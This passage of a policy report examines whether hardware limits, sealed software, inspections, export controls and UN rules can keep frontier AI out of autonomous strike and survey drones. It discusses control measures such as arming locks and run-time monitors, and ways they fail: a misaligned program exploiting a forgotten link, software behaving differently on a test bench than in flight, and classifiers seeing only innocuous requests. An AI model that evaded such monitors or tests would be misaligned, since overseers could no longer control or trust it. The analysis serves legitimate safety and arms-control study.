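At the target level, every premise fails, so no improvement to the drone's design could make the argument work. For general agency, only Reach and Alteration fail, and a designer can address both by removing the radio and sealing the drone. At the mission level, removing the radio would still leave two unknowns.

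How hard it is to alter the hardware also depends on who is trying. An army can open its own drone and solder in any parts it wants, while a thief needs tools and skill. A misaligned program already running on the drone can't add a memory chip or an antenna, although it may be able to exploit a link that someone forgot to disable. The argument from limited hardware is therefore much stronger against a misaligned AI system than against an owner who wants to misuse the drone.

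### Two drones compared

Two invented examples show how much the rest of the design matters. The first is a sealed survey drone, a 1-kilogram quadrotor that photographs a quarry. It has an Orin NX, a satellite navigation receiver and no radio link. Its maker has set the electronics in resin, and the computer runs only software the maker has digitally signed. Staff load each route by cable. The second is a strike drone with the same computer, a mesh radio and a warhead. A frontier model in a data centre sends it orders.

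| Premise | Survey drone: acting as a general agent in flight | Strike drone: attacking without a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Satisfied | Not satisfied: a detector is enough |
| Fit | Satisfied | True of a frontier model, but it makes no difference |
| Reach | Satisfied once the cable is out | Not satisfied: the drone gets its orders by radio |
| Alteration | Satisfied while the seal and signing key are secure | Not satisfied: the army controls the hardware and software |
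| Substitutes | Satisfied for now | Not satisfied |
| How long the argument is valid | As long as the seal holds, with a review every six months | Never valid |

The survey drone's weak point is its cable. A large model on the ground could write a program for the next flight, as Claude Fable 5 did in *Project Pilot*, and the drone would then benefit from that model without contacting it. The maker can close most of this gap by restricting the cable to lists of coordinates. Any update the maker signs could reopen it, so the maker has to redo the safety case for each update.

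As long as the seal works, better small models don't weaken this argument, because nobody can load them. Forecasts of AI progress matter only if someone has broken the seal or stolen the signing key, but a careful reviewer should assume that this will happen eventually. GovAI's shortest estimate is one year, so a review every six months would allow time to react. The reviewer should test models of up to 34 billion parameters. The memory holds only 21 billion at 4 bits per parameter, but it holds 34 billion at the 2.5 bits that Kim used. If any model of that size could plan unfamiliar missions reliably, the review should happen at once.

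This safety case does not rule out the survey drone chasing a person. The drone could do so with a detector of a few megabytes, and only the installed software and the seal prevent it. It also has no radio, so nobody can call it back. Its battery is a more dependable limit than its chip. In 19 minutes at 10 metres per second, the drone can fly at most about 11 kilometres, and no model can extend that range much.

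A strike drone could kill someone without anyone breaking the literal terms of a promise to run a frontier model only in the cloud. Suppose the model analyses satellite images and directs the drone to search a wood. The drone's own software then detects a truck and attacks it. The model never leaves the data centre, and no person approves the target. A classifier monitoring the model would have processed only a request to divide up a search area.

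Staff could not check the orders by hand either. If 200 such drones each received one order a minute, staff would have to check 12,000 orders an hour. At ten seconds per order, that would take more than 33 people reading without a break, and they would still not know what each drone found in its patch of woodland.

A safety case for this drone has to be a control argument. For instance, its designers could make the warhead impossible to arm until a named person approves the target. If the drone can't attack without a fresh approval, this control still works when the enemy jams the radio, but the army loses the attack. If the drone instead falls back on its own judgment, jamming removes human control. Armies at war have strong reasons to choose the fallback, and the size of the onboard computer doesn't affect that choice.

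### The case for hardware limits as one layer

A safeguard can be worth having even if it proves nothing by itself. Three safeguards that each stopped 80% of attempted misuse would together let through fewer than 1% of attempts if they failed independently, but 20% if they always failed on the same attempts. Defenders of hardware limits therefore need to show that these limits fail for different reasons from the other safeguards.

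In OpenAI's agreement, the contract and the classifiers would probably fail together. The contract permits whatever is lawful, and if Field's source is right, the classifiers have to allow it too, so a new legal opinion from the government could weaken both. The model's weights would still stay in the data centre unless OpenAI handed them over or somebody stole them. This is the best reason to value the cloud restriction, even if one accepts Anthropic's objection to it.

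Keeping the weights in the data centre also stops an enemy from recovering them from a crashed drone and removing all the safeguards added in training. If the drone uses a cloud model, the enemy recovers a radio and perhaps a password, which the company can cancel.

Hardware limits also make misuse more expensive. Enough T5000 modules to hold a trillion-parameter model would cost about $20,000 per drone, roughly twenty times the price of an Orin NX. Buying thousands of them would leave records of orders and payments that investigators could find, and whoever hosts a remote model has a log of the requests sent to it. The cheap, resold modules that are enough for target-level autonomy are much harder to trace.

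The remaining benefit is that a supplier could temporarily interrupt an army's operations by withdrawing a cloud model, much as SpaceX interrupted Russian operations by cutting off Russian forces' Starlink terminals. The interruption would be shorter if the army had an open-weight model ready on its own servers.

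## What inspectors, regulators and treaties could check on a device

The sealed survey drone is safe only if it has 16 gigabytes of memory, no radio and software that outsiders cannot replace. Its maker may know this, but an aviation regulator or a rival army would want to check. An inspector with a screwdriver can identify the memory and look for a radio within minutes. Finding out what the software does is much harder, and no single inspection can rule out later changes by the owner.

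### Five things an inspector can check

| Check | What it proves | How it could mislead | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type and memory | The largest model this drone could hold that day | The owner can swap the module later, and spare memory may or may not hold a second model | Little beyond the supplier |
| Radios and antennas | With none on board, nobody can steer or recall the drone by radio | The owner can plug one in later, an operator may use a fibre-optic cable instead, and a radio doesn't prove that a person is using it | Frequencies and defences against jamming |
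| Signed software | The drone runs a version that someone approved | Whoever holds the signing key can approve a different version | Nothing from the signature, a great deal from the code |
| Logs | What the system recorded, including any approval | A program can send the approval, and a crash can destroy the log | Tactics, locations and video |
| Power draw | How hard the chip works during the test | The software can behave differently in flight | Little, though very fine measurements can expose encryption keys |

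Inspectors can check a device's memory quickly, but the result can soon be out of date. NVIDIA's Orin Nano and Orin NX have the same outline and connector, so an owner can replace an 8-gigabyte module with a 16-gigabyte one in minutes. Random sampling can detect modules swapped before an inspection, but not those swapped afterward. If 5% of a large stock had the wrong module, inspectors who opened 60 randomly chosen drones would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

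Signed software gives better evidence. The maker computes a short fingerprint of the approved program, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it with a secret key. Each time the drone starts, its chip recalculates the hash and runs the program only if the hash matches the signed one. An inspector can also send the chip a random number and get it back with the current hash, both signed by a key inside the chip. The random number prevents the drone from reusing an old reply.

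Inspectors can use a hash to identify a program, but not to learn what it does. The hash may also leave out files that matter, such as a detector's weights or a list of targets, because many systems store these separately as data. An army holds its own signing keys, so it can approve new software the day after an inspection.

To learn more, inspectors would have to read the code, which governments are unlikely to allow. At United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Türkiye said the final report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to an automatic UN transcript.

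Logs could partly overcome this secrecy. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Gubrud and Altmann proposed that states record what the operator saw and did before each attack and keep the records themselves, with hashes to show that nobody had changed them. If someone questioned an attack, the state would open only the record of that attack. The record could show that an approval came before the strike, but not whether the operator studied the picture or whether a program gave the approval.

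Power readings are the weakest of the five. A chip that draws very little power is probably not running a large model at that moment, but a drone can behave differently on a test bench than in flight. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution during it. American regulators exposed this in 2015, after researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road.

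### The same drone with and without an operator

Suppose a drone's detector marks a truck and the software waits for an operator to confirm the attack. If the army removes the confirmation step from the software, the drone becomes autonomous, but its chip, camera and radio stay the same. Its power draw hardly changes either, since the detector was already running.

If a drone has neither a radio nor a fibre-optic cable, inspectors can conclude that nobody approved a target during its flight. That is why it mattered that investigators found no components for operator control in later V2U drones. But a person could still have picked the target before launch, as people have long done with cruise missiles.

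Hernandez, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Navigating the black box* that drones with identical hardware and AI raise different legal and ethical questions depending on how people use them. They recommend that policymakers look at how a mission is structured instead of how the AI reaches its decisions.

The definition that came out of the September talks makes a similar distinction, and it shows how little examining a device can establish. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. The chair said the test is what a system "is capable of", not its purpose or primary function. But the definition excludes a weapon sent against a specific group of targets that people have determined, such as a particular formation, the chair's example. If people name only a category and the system picks objects within it, the weapon is covered.

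An army could therefore send a drone to attack one column of trucks that an officer has identified, and the next day send it, with the same software, to attack any truck in a valley. By the chair's explanation, only the second use clearly counts as autonomous, so an inspector would have to see the orders to tell the two apart. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, Ireland objected that an officer's judgment about a group of targets also becomes less reliable the longer and farther the weapon flies.

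"Capable" is ambiguous too. It could mean capable with the software now on board, which inspectors would then need to understand, or capable after an update, which would cover nearly any armed drone with a camera and a cheap module. The chair's remarks are compatible with both readings, and a state that wanted to avoid inspections would presumably prefer the first.

### The case for small, fixed systems

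Limited hardware does help anyone trying to show that a machine is safe, because a small program that never changes is much easier to test than a large one that changes every month.

If a drone completes a number of independent test runs without an error, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate in those conditions is below about 3 divided by the number of runs. The limit is about 1% after 300 clean runs and about 1 in 10,000 after 30,000. This result applies only to the version tested. The maker of a sealed drone can do the 30,000 runs once, but a company that updates its model weekly would have to repeat them every week or argue that the update was harmless. Butler and colleagues warn that traditional testing becomes infeasible for millions of vehicles whose models keep updating.

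Timing is easier to guarantee as well. Worst-case execution time is the longest a program can take on a given chip, and engineers need it because a correct steering command can arrive too late to prevent a crash. Many small networks do the same calculations for every input. One with 13,000 multiplications, on a simple 100-megahertz processor that needs at most ten clock cycles for each, takes at most:

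13,000 × 10 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.0013 seconds

A language model has no such fixed time because its answers vary in length. A designer can cap the length. At the 0.110 seconds per token that Wu and colleagues measured for a 7-billion-parameter model, a 30-token answer would typically take 3.3 seconds. It could take longer, because programs on a graphics processor compete for memory and the chip slows when it gets hot. Engineers can add a safety margin to their measurements, but on a chip this complicated they can seldom prove that the margin is large enough.

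### What a proof about a network covers

For some very small networks, researchers have gone beyond testing and proved what the network will do. The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers stored the best advice for every situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too big for some aircraft computers. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and chooses one of five pieces of advice: no conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

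In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of these networks. One was that the network never advises that there is no conflict when another aircraft is near, straight ahead and approaching. The proof covers every combination of inputs within stated ranges, and no number of test flights could cover them all.

Each network has 300 units that either pass on a positive number or output zero. For any one combination of these states, the rest of the network is simple algebra, but 300 units allow 2^300 combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. The method avoids checking most of them by ruling out large groups at once. Some proofs still took many hours. For one property, the method found a case in which a network gave advice it should not have given, which is as useful to a designer as a proof.

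Networks that recognise objects are far larger than an ACAS Xu network, which has about 13,000 parameters. The smallest of Wang and colleagues' weed detectors has 2 million. The number of inputs is a bigger problem, because a colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million numbers, while an ACAS Xu network takes five.

Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017. A 2022 competition included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but it tested only tiny changes to particular photographs. Butler and colleagues estimate that formal methods able to handle multi-million-parameter models are five to eight years away. A proof about a model can also fail to hold when the model runs on a real chip. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that rounding can produce errors that a supposedly complete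 proof had excluded. Such differences are common. Michelson and colleagues' two computers, running the same model, gave different answers to about one question in nine.

Even a perfect proof would not show that a detector recognises targets correctly, because researchers can only prove what they can write as a formula. They can write "the distance is under 500 metres", but nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show an ambulance. They can prove that slightly changing each pixel of one photograph will not change the label. But if the detector has labelled an ambulance as a tank, this proof only shows that it will give slightly altered versions of the photograph the same wrong label. ACAS Xu avoided this problem because other equipment had already found the approaching aircraft and measured its position.

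### A simple controller that takes over

Engineers can also use run-time assurance, in which they leave the complicated software unproven and verify a small program that overrules it. Several times a second, a monitor checks whether a simple backup controller could still get the machine to safety. If the backup is about to lose that ability, the monitor gives it control.

For a drone that must stay inside a boundary, the monitor needs one formula:

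switching distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

For a drone flying at 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the backup has to take control 13 metres before the boundary. A real design would add a margin for wind and for errors in the drone's position. The calculation is the same whether a detector, a trillion-parameter model or a person is flying the drone.

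The US Air Force has used run-time monitoring with a safe fallback for human pilots since 2014. Software on the F-16 predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and pulls up if the pilot does not. It has saved at least ten pilots. Butler and colleagues expect civilian drone platforms with similar monitoring and fallbacks in three to five years, and expect proofs about large networks to take longer.

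Run-time assurance weakens the argument for limiting the main computer, because only the monitor and the backup have to be small. A monitor can enforce a boundary, a time limit or a minimum height. It can't enforce a rule against hitting ambulances, because that would require a simple, verified program that recognises them, and engineers don't have one.

The best use of this approach on a weapon is probably an arming lock like the one proposed for the strike drone. A separate chip would check the signature on each approval. The chip could be simple enough to prove correct, and inspectors could check it without seeing the detector's code. The lock would stop a faulty or misaligned program from attacking by itself, but an army could still remove it.

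### Could a rule cap memory or speed?

A treaty could instead limit the hardware of every weapon, for example by capping its memory. Such limits have worked for other weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement between exporting countries, applies its strictest rules to missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These thresholds make sense because range and payload largely determine how much damage a weapon can do, and engineers cannot get around them with better software.

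A memory cap strict enough to exclude the smallest weed detector would also exclude a good camera. The detector's weights fill about 4 megabytes at 16 bits, while a single uncompressed frame of high-definition colour video takes up 6.2 megabytes. A cap on operations per second has the same problem. The smallest YOLOv7 does roughly 14 billion operations per picture, so processing ten pictures a second takes about 0.1% of the operations per second that NVIDIA advertises for the Orin NX.

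A cap on onboard memory could keep frontier models off weapons for a while. A model with a trillion parameters needs far more than 16 gigabytes, and inspectors could measure a device's memory. But if models keep shrinking, negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap to preserve the gap between the models on weapons and frontier models. At the fast rate, where model size halves every 3.3 months, the cap would have to fall from 16 gigabytes to 4 in under seven months. At the slow rate, it would have to do so in 22 months. Treaties do not change that quickly. A cap would also have to cover vehicles and jets, where a large computer may be doing harmless work such as processing radar.

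Scharre and Lamberth suggested in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that countries could regulate a weapon's physical characteristics or observable behaviour, because they can seldom inspect its code. Limits on range, flight time or warhead would fit that advice better than a limit on memory. They would not prevent autonomy, but they would reduce the area a wrong decision could affect, and a software update could not undo them.

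### Export controls on small modules

American export law already contains a computing threshold, though its authors designed it for data centres. Rules from October 2023 use a score called total processing performance:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The main threshold is 4,800. Lower thresholds apply only to some chips designed or marketed for data centres, depending partly on how much computing they pack into a given area. The score excludes the speed-up from skipping multiplications by zero.

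| Processor | Score | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin NX | at most 157 × 8 = 1,256 | About a quarter |
| Jetson T5000 | 517 × 8 = 4,136 | Just under |
| H100, a 2022 data-centre processor | about 1,979 × 8 = 15,800 | More than three times |

Four T5000s can hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, yet none of them reaches the threshold. The threshold is based on a score that measures arithmetic, while the number of parameters a machine can hold depends on its memory. A December 2024 rule restricts high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in data-centre processors, but Jetson modules use a cheaper type that is common in phones. Lowering the threshold to cover the Orin NX would also cover a great many ordinary computers and game consoles.

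Russia faces much stricter rules. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export most chips and computers there, however slow, and it normally refuses applications. Jetson Orins have reached Russian drones anyway. CSIS identified AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems and found that American companies had made most of the processors, about 69% of the memory and 38% of the sensors. Most of these components are commercial parts that many civilian products also use.

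The modules' small size makes enforcement even harder. If all of the roughly 2,200 Molniya-2s that Russia reportedly launched in September 2025 had carried a Jetson module, the bare boards would have taken up about 70 litres, or roughly one large suitcase. Controls may still raise prices and interrupt deliveries, and counts of recovered parts cannot show how many more drones Russia would have built without the controls. But if thousands of modules get through, the controls are not evidence that an enemy's drones lack onboard AI.

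### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 rule for autonomous weapons, sets no limit on hardware. It is the directive behind the weapons clause in OpenAI's contract. It requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, checks of hardware and software, and realistic tests against an opponent who adapts. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. The Pentagon has to test the software again if it changes.

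Senior Pentagon officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. A weapon doesn't need review if it attacks only targets an operator has selected and has no mode designed for autonomous attack. Under the United Nations definition, by contrast, the designer's purpose doesn't matter. A drone that an update could make autonomous might avoid the Pentagon's review until someone wrote the update.

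The retesting rule gives the Pentagon a practical reason to prefer small, stable software, because each new version requires time at a test range. But the directive is of little use to outsiders as a check, because the Pentagon reviews its own weapons and can rewrite the rule, and the directive does not bind other armies.

### What the United Nations has agreed

International rules are further away. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, the last nine through a Group of Governmental Experts. The group adopted a final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

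An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains no limit on chips, memory or computing speed and no provision for one country to inspect another's weapons. Each state would review the legality of its own weapons, test them, and review changes that significantly affect how they choose targets. Sharing experience of legal reviews would be voluntary.

A later draft, from July 2026, went somewhat further by requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), in which the Red Cross urged states to keep those requirements. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the final text dropped all four, along with references to design and development, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it.

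The cuts also removed wording where a hardware rule might have fitted. The closest the December draft came to controlling hardware was to say that states should refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. In another United Nations transcript, Austria said that a paragraph the chair deleted in September had covered manufacturing, and Armenia regretted that the text did not address transfers and diversion.

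The Red Cross also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Inspectors could check the list of things a drone's detector can recognise, but finding people on it would not show that the drone targets them, because it might be using the detector to avoid them. Standard YOLO models already recognise people, who are one of the 80 categories in the COCO photographs used to train them.

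Other limits in the December draft would suit a small verified monitor much better. The draft asked states to restrict the area and duration of an operation and the number of attacks, to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission, and to make sure it can be deactivated or neutralises itself. A monitor needs very little computing to enforce limits on area, time and number of attacks. Inspectors could test all three on a sample of drones without learning how the detector works, but they would still have to trust the owner not to replace the monitor before a battle.

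On 21 November 2026 the convention's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted a binding agreement, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a text.

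According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia had already said in September that states should decide the forms and methods of human control for themselves. That makes mutual inspections unlikely under this convention. Some observers want willing countries to negotiate stronger rules elsewhere, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might then stay out.

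Another reason not to base an agreement on memory is that a cap chosen now could be obsolete by the time negotiators finish the text. GovAI's earliest date for fitting a model as good as today's best on most drones is late 2027. A limit on how long a weapon may search for targets would not become outdated in this way.
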